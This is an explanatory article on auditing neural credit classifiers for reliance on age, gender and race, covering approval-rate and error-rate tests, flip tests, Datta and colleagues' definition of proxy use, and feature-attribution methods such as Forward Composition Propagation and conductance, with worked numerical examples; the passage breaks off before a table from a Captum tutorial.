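# Auditing a credit classifier for reliance on age, gender and other protected attributes by examining its hidden units

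## Credit classifiers, protected attributes and the limits of output tests

A credit classifier is a trained model that takes an applicant's data, such as income, savings and loan size, and either classifies the applicant as a good or bad risk or returns a score that the lender uses to make that decision. Lenders use these models for mortgages, credit cards and small consumer loans. Many countries have laws that restrict treating people differently based on protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as age, gender and race.

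An auditor can check whether a classifier relies on a protected attribute through an output audit or an internal audit. An output audit uses only the applications and the resulting decisions. An internal audit also uses the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes. In a neural network those numbers have no labels, so an internal audit needs a method for interpreting them. Forward Composition Propagation, for example, assigns each number a set of signed shares, one for every feature of the applicant. Output audits are cheaper and need less access, so the reason to do an internal audit is to answer questions that an output audit leaves open.

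### One applicant in a small network

Marta, an invented applicant, is 30, wants to borrow 6,000 euros and has spent four years in her job. The lender's software first converts these three figures into inputs between 0 and 1. Her loan amount becomes 0.6 (out of a maximum of 10,000 euros), her age 0.2 (on a scale from 20 to 70) and her job tenure 0.2 (out of a maximum of 20 years).

Next come the hidden units, also called neurons. Each one multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the network has two hidden units:

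- H1 = ReLU(1.0 × amount − 0.5 × age − 0.5 × tenure + 0.1)
- H2 = ReLU(−1.0 × amount + 1.0 × age + 1.0 × tenure + 0.3)

For Marta, H1 is 0.5 and H2 is 0.1. These values are the units' activations, which vary by applicant. Two output units then combine the activations, each with its own weights. In this example, "bad credit" equals H1, which is 0.5, and "good credit" equals 2 × H2 + 0.2, which is 0.4. Because the "bad credit" output is larger, the lender turns Marta down.

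This is called a feed-forward network because numbers move only from the inputs towards the outputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the record of past loans. Nobody assigned H1 the meaning "large loan, short record". A reader may describe it that way after looking at the weights, but such descriptions soon stop being obvious when a network has dozens of inputs and several layers.

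### Disparity, reliance and encoding

A disparity is a difference in decisions or errors between groups, whatever its cause, such as a lender refusing younger applicants more often than older ones. A model relies on a protected attribute if its decisions depend on that attribute or a proxy for it, so that changing this information inside the model would change some decisions. Encoding is a weaker condition than reliance. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts a model as encoding a group when someone can predict group membership from the hidden representation better than chance.

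A model can encode an attribute without using it. For example, one hidden unit might hold risk + age and another risk − age, where "risk" depends only on the loan amount and savings, and both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives exactly twice the age, but an output unit that adds the two receives twice the risk because age cancels out. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about medical networks, where finding a patient's race in the last hidden layer is not sufficient evidence that the prediction layer uses it.

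The clearest side-by-side measurements of the three quantities also come from medicine. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 230,697 X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They could predict a patient's sex from the models' internal representations with an AUROC of 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when they subtracted the part of the representation that tracked sex and refitted the disease classifier, its AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but subtracting it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018. Subtracting race lowered it by only 0.0015, while the performance gap between racial groups averaged 0.069.

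However, the subtraction removed only linear traces, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. Individual decisions can also change in ways that offset one another, even when AUROC stays stable. Still, the rankings by encoding and by dependence differed so much that neither can replace the other.

### Comparing approval rates and error rates

The simplest output test compares approval rates. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for credit, and we know which of them would repay.

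| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 80 |
| Approved among these | 54 | 72 |
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Approved among these | 10 | 5 |
| Approved in all | 64 | 77 |

The classifier approves 64% of the younger group and 77% of the older group. Lenders call the ratio of these two rates, about 0.83, an adverse impact ratio. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), by an author at the lender Upstart, describes it as a common check in lending. The classifier does not satisfy statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates.

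The classifier does, however, pass a test based on error rates. In both groups, it approves 90% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default, so it satisfies the condition known as equal odds.

The conflict follows from how approval rates are calculated. If a classifier approves the same share T of repayers and the same share F of defaulters in each group, the gap in approval rates equals (T − F) times the gap in repayment rates, here 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13. The approval gap is zero only if the groups repay equally often or if T equals F, in which case the classifier doesn't distinguish repayers from defaulters. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) works through similar cases. An auditor has to decide before running the test whether the gap in approval rates or the gap in error rates matters.

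Either comparison can show that a disparity exists and how large it is, but not why it exists, since younger applicants may be asking for larger loans. The error-rate test is also limited in practice because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Both test results depend on the model's cutoff as well as its scores. Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that a lender can change the result by moving the cutoff, without changing any applicant's score.

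### The flip test

A flip test changes only the protected attribute in an application and checks whether the decision changes. If Marta's age is raised from 30 to 50, her age input goes from 0.2 to 0.6, H1 falls to 0.3 and H2 rises to 0.5. "Bad credit" is now 0.3 and "good credit" 1.2, so the lender approves the loan. This one pair of applications is enough to show that the network uses age directly, at least for applicants like her, because her savings, loan size and other inputs are the same in both.

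Unchanged decisions prove less, because they cover only the applications the auditor tried. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses this limit with software that reads a network's weights and can prove, for whole ranges of applications at once, that the sensitive input makes no difference. In a small example, the network takes a loan amount and an age as inputs. The software certified that age made no difference for requests up to half the maximum amount. Between 54% and 75% of the maximum, it found that two people asking for the same sum could get different answers because of age. Above 75%, it reached no conclusion within the computing limit the researchers had set.

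The larger limit of a flip test is that it only works when the protected attribute is an input. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) gives the example of a hiring model whose only inputs are hair length and work experience, both of which correlate with gender in the data. Its method pairs each woman with a similar man, minimising the total distance between partners, and collects the pairs in which the model treats the two people differently. This can expose harm that group averages don't show. For example, a model may hire men and women at equal rates but favour women with long hair and reject women with short hair.

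The pairs also hint at the cause. In the example, the rejected women had much less work experience than the men they were paired with, and work experience did drive those decisions. But Black and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison alone could not establish this, because experience might have been a proxy for some other feature.

### Why dropping the attribute does not end the matter

A lender can make a flip test on age impossible by deleting age from the inputs, but Urban and colleagues show why the network can still disadvantage older applicants. If the applicant's ZIP code replaces age in their example, and older people cluster in certain areas, a network that refuses large loans in those areas treats older applicants much as before, even though it never receives their age.

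The ZIP code is a proxy, a feature strongly associated with a protected attribute. Other proxies can be harder to spot. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* separates simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, which are combinations of features. Income, sector and employment history may each be weak predictors of gender but predict it fairly well together. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, could partly reconstruct gender from the other features in Taiwanese credit-card data, with an AUROC of 0.65. A classifier does not necessarily use the proxies available to it, so a formal definition of proxy use must also require that the proxy affect the decision.

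### What a good output audit achieves

The framework in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) is a fairer benchmark for internal audits than a bare comparison of approval rates, against which they often look impressive. It uses significance tests instead of rules of thumb. One such rule is the American hiring guideline that treats a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. For approval rates, the test is the ordinary chi-squared test of independence. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if decisions and gender were unrelated.

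Six kinds of model were trained on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 consumer loans. All six failed the approval-rate test at the 5% level when gender was among the inputs. When gender was removed, only the neural network, which had one hidden layer of 20 units, still failed (p = 0.0067). It also failed when men and women were compared within two clusters of similar borrowers, although it passed the test of equal odds. No single feature in the data was strongly associated with both gender and default, so the most likely source of the network's failures is a combination of features.

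The framework also lets an auditor look for the features responsible for a failed test without examining the model's internals. The auditor sets one feature to the same value for every applicant and repeats the test on the unchanged model. One decision tree failed with p = 0.0216. When Hurlin and colleagues recorded every applicant as having no telephone, the p-value rose to 0.52 and the model lost almost no accuracy. When they deleted credit history and retrained, the new tree still failed, which they attributed to correlated features taking its place.

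These German results need serious caution because the data don't reliably record sex. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same records, sex cannot be recovered from them because single men and women who are not single share a code. The six models were also tested on the same loans they were trained on. The experiment therefore demonstrates the method better than it shows how the models treat women. A second run, on Taiwanese credit-card clients, avoided the training-data problem by holding back 8,575 clients for testing. The neural network and a boosted-tree model failed the approval-rate test, and the others passed.

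Atif and Giudici applied formal testing to a much larger sample, 446,902 mortgage applications filed in New York State in 2017. They left race out of the inputs of four models, one of them a neural network with 128 hidden units, and compared the size of each model's errors across racial groups. To see what differences chance alone would produce, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times. All four models failed the test, and still failed after the purpose of the loan was removed, although this improved their fairness score more than removing any other feature. With about 134,000 applications in the test set, even a modest difference would be statistically significant, so failing the test does little to show how large the differences were. The models also predicted whether lenders had refused an application, rather than whether the borrower would have repaid.

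### What opening the model might add

An audit of this standard can show that a gap exists and that chance is a poor explanation for it. It can often identify a feature that, when neutralised, makes the gap undetectable. It does not show how the model combines that feature with others, which matters for the neural network that failed without gender. Suppose a network trained without age has a hidden unit that rises for applicants with short tenure, a rented home and no property. That unit may track youth more closely than any of those three features does. An auditor with the weights and activations can locate the unit, see which features feed it, measure how much the outputs depend on it, and change its value to see which decisions change.

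*NeuronFair* (2021), an early attempt at this, starts from decisions that change when gender changes and looks for neurons whose activation correlates with those changes. Such a correlation is worth investigating, but it calls for as much caution as evidence that a unit encodes gender, because a unit may track gender closely without affecting the outcome.

Some questions would remain open even if an auditor could read the whole network. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) gives the example of the debt-to-income ratio. A method that attributes part of a decision to each feature may find that this ratio weighs heavily for minority applicants, without showing whether it measures their risk of default or reflects past inequality. Examining the hidden units cannot settle this either, because the answer depends on how those applicants came to have their debts and incomes.

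## A definition of reliance based on a model's intermediate steps

A hidden unit can be associated with gender without affecting the decision, so finding such a unit doesn't show that the model relies on gender. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal definition that also requires influence. It treats a trained model as a program and examines the intermediate values the program computes between the application and the decision. A model has "proxy use" of a protected attribute if one of those values is associated with the attribute and also influences the decision.

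### Four banks

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with four invented ways of deciding on home loans. Applicants come from four ZIP codes. Almost everyone in two of them, w1 and w2, is white, and almost everyone in the other two, b1 and b2, is black. The bank may also know how much each applicant wants a loan, which is unrelated to race.

- **Explicit use:** the bank accepts white applicants and refuses black applicants.
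- **Inferred use:** the bank never sees race, but accepts everyone from w1 and w2 and refuses everyone from b1 and b2.
- **No use:** the bank accepts applicants from w1 and b1 and refuses those from w2 and b2. The accepted areas might be the suburbs, for instance.
- **Masked use:** in w1 and w2 the bank accepts only keen applicants. In b1 and b2 it accepts only applicants who are not keen, and who will probably turn the loan down.

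A flip test on race detects the explicit bank, and comparing approval rates detects the inferring bank. The other two banks both approve half of each group, although only one of them, the masked bank, works out applicants' race.

### Measuring association and influence

The measure of association uses entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If half the applicants are white and half black, race has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. Let Z be the protected attribute and X the intermediate value. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows X, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is

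1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

This is a form of normalised mutual information. It equals 0 when X and Z are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, regardless of how their values are labelled. Intermediate scores look low to anyone used to percentages. With two groups of equal size, a yes/no test that matches race for 90% of each group scores only 0.36, and one that matches for 70% scores 0.06.

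The formula measures how well each variable predicts the other. In the example, an applicant's full ZIP code reveals race, but race does not reveal which of two ZIP codes the applicant lives in, so the association is 0.5. Datta and colleagues wanted this stricter measure because a model's inputs, when there are many, can nearly always be combined to predict a protected attribute. A one-way measure would therefore flag most models because of the data they receive.

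This strictness has odd results. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but knowing the user's sex hardly narrows down the locker number, so the number is a poor proxy by this measure. Datta's group replied that the proxy is the locker room, which a program can compute from the locker number.

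Influence is the probability that an applicant's decision changes when the intermediate value is replaced with another applicant's and all of the first applicant's data stays the same. Both applicants are chosen at random. In practice, an auditor sets a minimum for association, ε, and a minimum for influence, δ, and reports every intermediate value that reaches both.

### The masked bank in numbers

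Suppose there are 200 white and 200 black applicants, with 100 applicants in each of the four ZIP codes, and half of each racial group is keen. For simplicity, assume each ZIP code has applicants of only one race.

| Bank | Offers to white applicants | Offers to black applicants | Intermediate step | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 200 | 0 | Race | 1 | 0.5 |
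| Inferred use | 200 | 0 | Is the ZIP code b1 or b2? | 1 | 0.5 |
| No use | 100 | 100 | Is the ZIP code w1 or b1? | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked use | 100 | 100 | Is the ZIP code b1 or b2? | 1 | 0.5 |

The masked bank makes its offers to 100 keen white applicants and 100 black applicants who are not keen. Its ZIP-code test separates the races perfectly, so the association is 1. A randomly chosen second applicant comes from the other kind of area half the time. The first applicant's decision flips in each of those cases, so the influence is 0.5.

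These numbers follow the decision tree that Datta and colleagues drew. Their text describes a slightly different bank that lends to the white population and also to people with low interest. That bank would make 200 offers to white applicants and 100 to black applicants, so an ordinary comparison of approval rates would reveal the disparity.

An auditor could catch even the bank in the drawing without access to the model's internals. An auditor who looks only at keen applicants finds that all 100 white applicants got an offer and none of the 100 black applicants did. Datta and colleagues cite software by Tramèr and colleagues that searches for such subgroups, and regard it as complementary to their own method. An auditor who can submit invented applications could also try all eight combinations of ZIP code and interest and reconstruct the bank's rule. The example therefore proves only that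 overall approval rates can hide proxy use. Access to the internals becomes more valuable as the number of features grows, since thirty yes/no features define more than a billion kinds of applicant.

Whether an auditor reports the no-use bank depends on the thresholds. The full ZIP code is one of the values in the program, and its association and influence are both 0.5. An auditor who sets ε at 0.5 or lower will therefore report this bank too, even though it is harmless.

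### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

It would be neater to define proxy use by a model's behaviour, meaning the decision it returns for each possible application, and to ignore how it gets there. Datta and colleagues prove, in what they call Theorem 1, that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

- **Explicit use:** if the protected attribute is an input and changing it can change the decision, the model has proxy use.
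- **Preprocessing:** suppose a model has proxy use, and its other inputs determine one input exactly. A model that calculates that input for itself, instead of receiving it, still has proxy use.
- **Dummy:** adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** if the inputs carry no information about the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), gives the proof, which a small lending example can illustrate. Let G be the applicant's group (0 or 1), and let S be 1 if the applicant has savings and 0 otherwise. Half of each group has savings. Let C be a code that is 1 when G and S differ and 0 when they match. A bank receives C and G, and lends when C and G differ.

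Changing G while C stays the same changes the decision, so by the explicit-use property this bank has proxy use of group. Giving it S as an extra input that it ignores doesn't change this. If the bank then calculates C from S and G instead of receiving it, the preprocessing property implies that it still has proxy use. But the bank now compares S with G and then compares the result with G again, which undoes the first comparison, so it lends exactly when S is 1. Since G no longer affects any decision, the dummy property allows the bank to drop it. The bank now lends only to savers, and savings are unrelated to group, so the independence property requires that it has no proxy use, which means the four properties contradict each other.

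Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the definition depend on how the program is written. A program that brings in G and then cancels it has proxy use, while one that only reads S does not. As a result, two programs can return the same decision for every applicant even though only one has proxy use. Their software reduces this problem a little by regrouping sums, so that x1 + x2 + x3 counts as containing x1 + x3. It does not protect against a lender who rewrites a program to hide a proxy, and Datta and colleagues assume that the lender cooperates.

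This definition counts a program that uses G and then cancels its effect as relying on G, even though applicants get the same decisions from it as from a program that never uses G. A positive result is therefore firm evidence about how a model computes its decisions, but the auditor still has to check whether the attribute affects those decisions.

### Detected use and acceptable use

A detected proxy use is not automatically discrimination. US law, for example, may excuse a proxy that serves a business necessity. Datta and colleagues leave the separate decision about whether a use is acceptable to a "normative judgment oracle", which in a company would usually be a compliance team with legal, ethical and technical expertise. The team can use the measurements to identify the specific uses it needs to judge. Choosing ε and δ is also a value judgement.

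The experiments show why the two steps should be kept separate. Datta and colleagues used data from a set of about 48,000 US census records to train a decision tree to predict high income, which they treated as approval for a loan. They had removed gender from the data, but the tree's first test used the applicant's relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". They judged this use of relationship status inappropriate. Their repair algorithm, which replaces parts of a model with constants, kept the first test but simplified another further down one branch. This reduced both the influence of the relationship test and the whole tree's association with gender.

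The companion paper looked for proxies for marital status in the same records. Removing the relationship feature and retraining produced a new proxy that a list of suspicious single features would not have included. It combined an age of 31 or younger, a particular sex and a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50, and its association and influence were both about 0.1.

Other proxies were easier to defend. A model predicting which pupils would get poor grades used short study time, a proxy for drinking alcohol that was also plainly relevant to grades. Datta and colleagues considered it justifiable for a model targeting credit-card advertisements to use income, a proxy for health. They were more doubtful about another advertising model, which gave worse outcomes to people with more children.

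The only experiment on actual credit decisions used records of 125 Japanese applicants. The records came with an expert's lending rules, one of which refused unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree without gender as an input. The association between its decisions and gender was 0.005, which is hard to tell from zero in a sample that small. The tree's first split, on whether the applicant was jobless, had an association with gender of 0.020. This is still weak, and they suggest that a lender could defend asking about joblessness as a business necessity.

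They found a similar pattern in the promotion rules for 118 firefighters in New Haven, the subject of a US Supreme Court case. The complete rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its two branches, for lieutenants and captains, had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. As with the masked bank, the branches had stronger associations than the complete rule, but the differences are far too small to show that masking is common.

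In a more controlled test, Datta and colleagues planted proxies by inserting a tree that predicted alcohol use into random positions in a tree that predicted grades. Their algorithm found the inserted tree every time. Because the algorithm checks every eligible expression, this mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

### Proxies spread over many variables

In a linear regression model, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs, a proxy can be spread thinly over dozens of terms. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapts the definition to this case. An intermediate step is any sum that includes between 0% and 100% of each term. Association is the squared correlation between that sum and the protected attribute, and influence is the sum's variance divided by the variance of the model's prediction. Finding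 the most influential sum above a given association is then an optimisation problem, which took less than a second to solve in the paper's experiments.

One model was trained to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The variable most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with it. A combination of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, so inspecting the variables one at a time would have understated the strongest proxy.

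Another combination had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the prediction. Other terms cancelled most of that variation. The cancellation behind Theorem 1 therefore occurs in ordinary trained models, and a quantity can have a large influence score even when it is mostly cancelled before the output.

Yeom and colleagues also built part of the judgement about which proxies are acceptable into the search. An auditor can name one variable whose use is justified, and the search then ignores proxies that are strong because of that variable. They tried this on a linear approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. When they exempted gang membership, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. The method allows only one exempt variable, which would be a problem for a lender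 that wants to justify income, debt and repayment history together.

### Rival definitions of a proxy

The definition doesn't consider why a feature predicts the outcome, whereas the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy as a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests their definition on two cases. In the first, a life insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only through its link to the disease, so it is a proxy. In the second, a lender's algorithm uses ZIP codes and turns away many black and Latino borrowers. ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income and would still predict repayment within each racial group, so they aren't a proxy under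 this definition, although many people would call them a proxy for race.

Hellman also considers an alternative criterion, which is whether past discrimination explains the correlation. The ZIP codes meet it, but the support group probably doesn't, because people might join one even in a society that had never discriminated against them. US constitutional law instead requires an intention to select people by the protected attribute, and a trained model has no intentions of its own.

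Datta and colleagues' definition can count the ZIP codes as a proxy but would probably miss the support group. Suppose 1% of applicants carry the genetic disposition, a tenth of those carriers join the group, and nobody else does. Every member then has the disposition, but the association is only 0.08 because most carriers are not members. The influence cannot exceed 0.002, since two random applicants almost never differ in membership. Both measures are averages over all applicants, so they are poor at detecting harm to a small group. An auditor worried about such a group should calculate the influence separately for its members.

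Tschantz makes the opposite complaint, that definitions based on association and use include too much. A genetic test for sickle cell disease is associated with race and determines the diagnosis, but it would be strange to call it a proxy for race. Many learning algorithms also make at least slight use of every available feature, so an auditor who looks long enough will find proxies everywhere. Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination is a cluster of related concerns with no single correct definition. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, compares models instead of setting fixed thresholds, and recommends whichever of two equally accurate models has the weaker proxies in total. This comparison is often more practical for a lender choosing between candidate models.

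Hellman argues that "proxy" is a normative word, since calling a feature a proxy for race means that it should be treated as if it were race. On that view, a high score for association and influence is never enough to show that something is a proxy in the sense that matters to the law. Datta and colleagues can accept most of this, because they leave the normative judgment to their ruling on whether a use is acceptable. But if Hellman is right, their measurements establish only a fact about the model.

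### Applying the definition to a hidden unit

In a neural network, the intermediate value can be the activation of a hidden unit, and the rest of the program is the later layers and the other units that feed them. For example, an applicant aged 50 who is otherwise identical to Marta has an H1 of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Swapping that value into Marta's calculation, while keeping her H2 the same, lowers "bad credit" below "good credit" (0.4), and the lender approves the loan. The influence of H1 is the share of random pairs of applicants for whom such a swap changes the decision.

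Datta and colleagues did not try this. Their software handled linear models, decision trees, forests of trees and rule lists, and they expected deep networks to need new techniques because of their size. Even a small network is a problem for the association measure, which assumes that an intermediate value can take only a limited number of values. A hidden unit may have a different activation for each of 1,000 applicants. If half of them are young, the formula gives about 0.10 for every such unit, even if it has nothing to do with age.

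The auditor has to sort the activations into bins, and the choice of bins changes the measured association. For a unit that separates young from old perfectly, two bins divided at the right point give an association of 1, while ten equally full bins give 0.30. The auditor should therefore fix the bins before the test and use the same ones for every unit.

Several units can also form a strong proxy together even if each is a weak one alone, as the 58 variables did in the crime model. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can miss such proxies because it examines single expressions. Checking every group of units is feasible only for very small networks, because 20 units form more than a million groups and 128 units form about 3 × 10^38.

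Testing units one at a time can also raise false alarms. In the earlier network whose units hold risk + age and risk − age, age normally cancels out. But replacing only the first unit's value with another applicant's brings in that applicant's age, which can change the decision.

A unit can even pass each test because of a different piece of information. Suppose it has four equally common values, one for each combination of young or old and high or low risk, and the later layers respond only to the risk. Its association with age and its influence are both 0.5, but age never affects a decision. To rule this out, an auditor has to change the age information without changing the risk, or use scores that trace each feature into the hidden units to find out what the unit combines.

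## Tracing each applicant feature into the hidden units

An auditor who suspects that a hidden unit combines age with loan size needs to know how much each feature contributes to that unit. The weights in the first hidden layer come close to measuring this, because its units receive the features directly. Units in later layers receive only other units' activations, so their weights don't correspond to anything in the loan application.

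Two methods avoid this problem. Forward Composition Propagation (FCP) carries a list of feature shares forward through the network, one layer at a time. Conductance calculates how much of a change in the network's output passes from each feature through each unit.

### How Forward Composition Propagation works

*Forward Composition Propagation for Explainable Neural Reasoning* (Grau, Nápoles and colleagues, 2021; journal version February 2024) describes every unit with a composition vector, which holds one number for each of the applicant's features. The method works on a trained network and needs its weights and the activations for one applicant.

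Each input begins with a vector that marks it as itself. In Marta's network, the loan amount gets (1, 0, 0), age gets (0, 1, 0) and job tenure gets (0, 0, 1). For each unit i in the next layer, FCP then calculates a raw value for every feature k:

rᵢₖ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × cⱼₖ × |aⱼ|

The sum runs over all units j in the previous layer. Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit j to unit i, cⱼₖ is the composition value that unit j already has for feature k, and |aⱼ| is the size of unit j's activation, ignoring its sign. The raw values have no fixed scale, so FCP divides each one by the sum of their absolute values:

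cᵢₖ = rᵢₖ / Σᵥ |rᵢᵥ|

The result is the composition value, which always lies between −1 and 1. Its sign is meant to show whether the feature pushes the unit up or down, and its size how strongly it does so compared with the other features. The absolute values for each unit add up to 1, so an age value of −0.3 means that age accounts for 30% of the total push on the unit and pushes it down. FCP repeats the two calculations for each layer until it reaches the outputs.

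### The paper's example, recalculated

Grau and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. The inputs are x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.8. Every unit uses a sigmoid, an activation function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns zero into 0.5. There are no constants. The weights are:

| | to h1 | to h2 | to h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
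| from x1 | −0.01 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| from x2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

| | to o1 | to o2 |
|---|---|---|
| from h1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| from h2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| from h3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For h1, the raw value of x1 is 0.5 × −0.01 = −0.005 and that of x2 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Their absolute values add up to 0.325, and dividing by this gives −0.02 and 0.98. So h1 consists almost entirely of x2. The other units follow in the same way:

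| Unit | Activation | Raw value of x1 | Raw value of x2 | Composition vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.58 | −0.005 | 0.320 | (−0.02, 0.98) |
| h2 | 0.52 | 0.150 | −0.080 | (0.65, −0.35) |
| h3 | 0.71 | 0.400 | 0.480 | (0.45, 0.55) |
| o1 | 0.63 | 0.023 | 0.550 | (0.04, 0.96) |
| o2 | 0.51 | 0.167 | −0.148 | (0.53, −0.47) |

Each feature reaches an output through three hidden units, so its raw value in that output is the sum of three contributions. For x1 in o1, these are −0.006 through h1, −0.067 through h2 and 0.096 through h3, which add up to 0.023. The contributions through h2 and h3 largely cancel, so x1 has a share of only 0.04.

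The paper prints 0.5338 and −0.466 as the raw values for o2, but these are already normalised. The correct raw values are 0.167 and −0.148, and the final vectors are right.

### Four design choices

FCP gives no share to the constant that each unit adds to its sum (called the "bias weight", though it has nothing to do with discrimination), because the constant doesn't belong to any feature. Marta's H2 has composition values of −0.6 for the loan amount, 0.2 for age and 0.2 for tenure, so on balance her features push the unit down. ReLU would hold it at zero if the constant of 0.3 did not raise the sum to 0.1. Grau and colleagues advise keeping these constants small during training, which helps a lender building a new model but not an auditor examining an existing one.

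FCP also uses the absolute value of each activation. Some activation functions produce negative values, and Grau and colleagues treat the size of an activation, whatever its sign, as a measure of how much the unit matters. They prefer this to setting negative values to zero, as some gradient-based methods do. A composition value in the first hidden layer therefore always has the same sign as the weight, unless the input is zero. H1 has a weight of −0.5 on age, so age can never have a positive value in H1. In later layers the sign can differ between applicants.

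Each explanation holds for one applicant. For Marta, the shares in H1 are 0.75 for the loan amount, −0.125 for age and −0.125 for tenure. For the otherwise identical applicant aged 50, they are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. The loan amount's share is smaller for the second applicant, although the loan and the weights are the same, because age has a larger share. To describe a unit in general, an auditor has to run FCP on many applicants and summarise the results.

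Finally, the method needs structured data, meaning a table in which every column has a fixed meaning. It suits loan applications but would not suit photographs, where a single pixel has no set role.

Grau and colleagues tested FCP on eight benchmark datasets with between 11 and 202 features. They ranked the features by average composition value, then replaced each one with its mean, one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. The networks' performance dropped notably as they replaced the top features. This is reasonable evidence that the ranking picks out features the decision depends on, although performance would eventually fall in any order. However, the ranking came from the output units, so the test did not check the composition values for hidden units, which are the reason to use FCP.

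### How conductance works

In 2018, Datta, Fredrikson and other researchers proposed internal influence, a score for how strongly a network's output responds to a hidden unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) argue in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that a score should also include how the unit responds to the input. Suppose a unit turns an input x into −x, which then becomes the output. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the unit's internal influence is +1 because the score ignores how the unit responds to x. Their alternative, conductance, includes both responses and gives −1.

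Conductance builds on a method called integrated gradients, which scores only the inputs. An auditor first chooses a baseline, x′, which is an application to compare the real one with. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real application, x. At each point it measures the gradient, which is the rate at which the output F changes when a feature changes slightly, and it adds these rates up. Conductance splits each rate into the part that passes through a given hidden unit y:

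Cond(i, y) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real application, and both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). ∂y/∂xᵢ is the unit's response to feature i, and ∂F/∂y is the output's response to the unit. Summing over all features gives the unit's total conductance.

The method's most useful property, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call completeness, is that the conductances of all units in any one hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real application and the output for the baseline. Contributions that cancel in the output therefore also cancel in the sum of conductances. In the earlier network that adds risk + age from one unit to risk − age from another, an age input of 0.2 contributes +0.2 through the first unit and −0.2 through the second, measured from a baseline of zero.

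The path from baseline to application matters because a unit can reach its maximum output partway along it. Suppose y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). (The paper prints max(y, 1), but its figures only make sense with a minimum.) At x = 1 the output is already at its maximum, so a small change in x has no effect and the gradient is zero. A score based on that point alone would rate y as irrelevant. Conductance also counts the earlier part of the path, where the output was still rising, and gives y the full score of 1.

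### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an age score. Marta is 30, which gives her an age input of 0.2. If the baseline has all inputs set to zero, representing a 20-year-old with no job tenure who is asking for no money, her age contributes −0.1 to "bad credit" through H1. If the baseline is the otherwise identical 50-year-old, her age contributes +0.2. Both figures are correct because this network prefers older applicants, so being 30 counts slightly in her favour compared with being 20 and against her compared with being 50. An auditor who reports a conductance for age should therefore always state the baseline.

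Software makes the choice of baseline easy to overlook. Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, the documentation of a widely available library for interpreting neural networks, gives zero as the default baseline for every input. Zero may be a sensible baseline for an image, where it represents black, but its meaning for a loan applicant depends on how the lender scaled the data. If the lender rescaled age so that the average is zero, the default compares each applicant with someone of average age.

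A tutorial from Captum applies conductance to a small table of data with age and sex among the inputs. The network predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. It has 12 inputs, a hidden layer of 12 units and another of 8, and it was right for 82% of the passengers held back for testing. These are the average contributions to predicted survival through two units in the first hidden layer:

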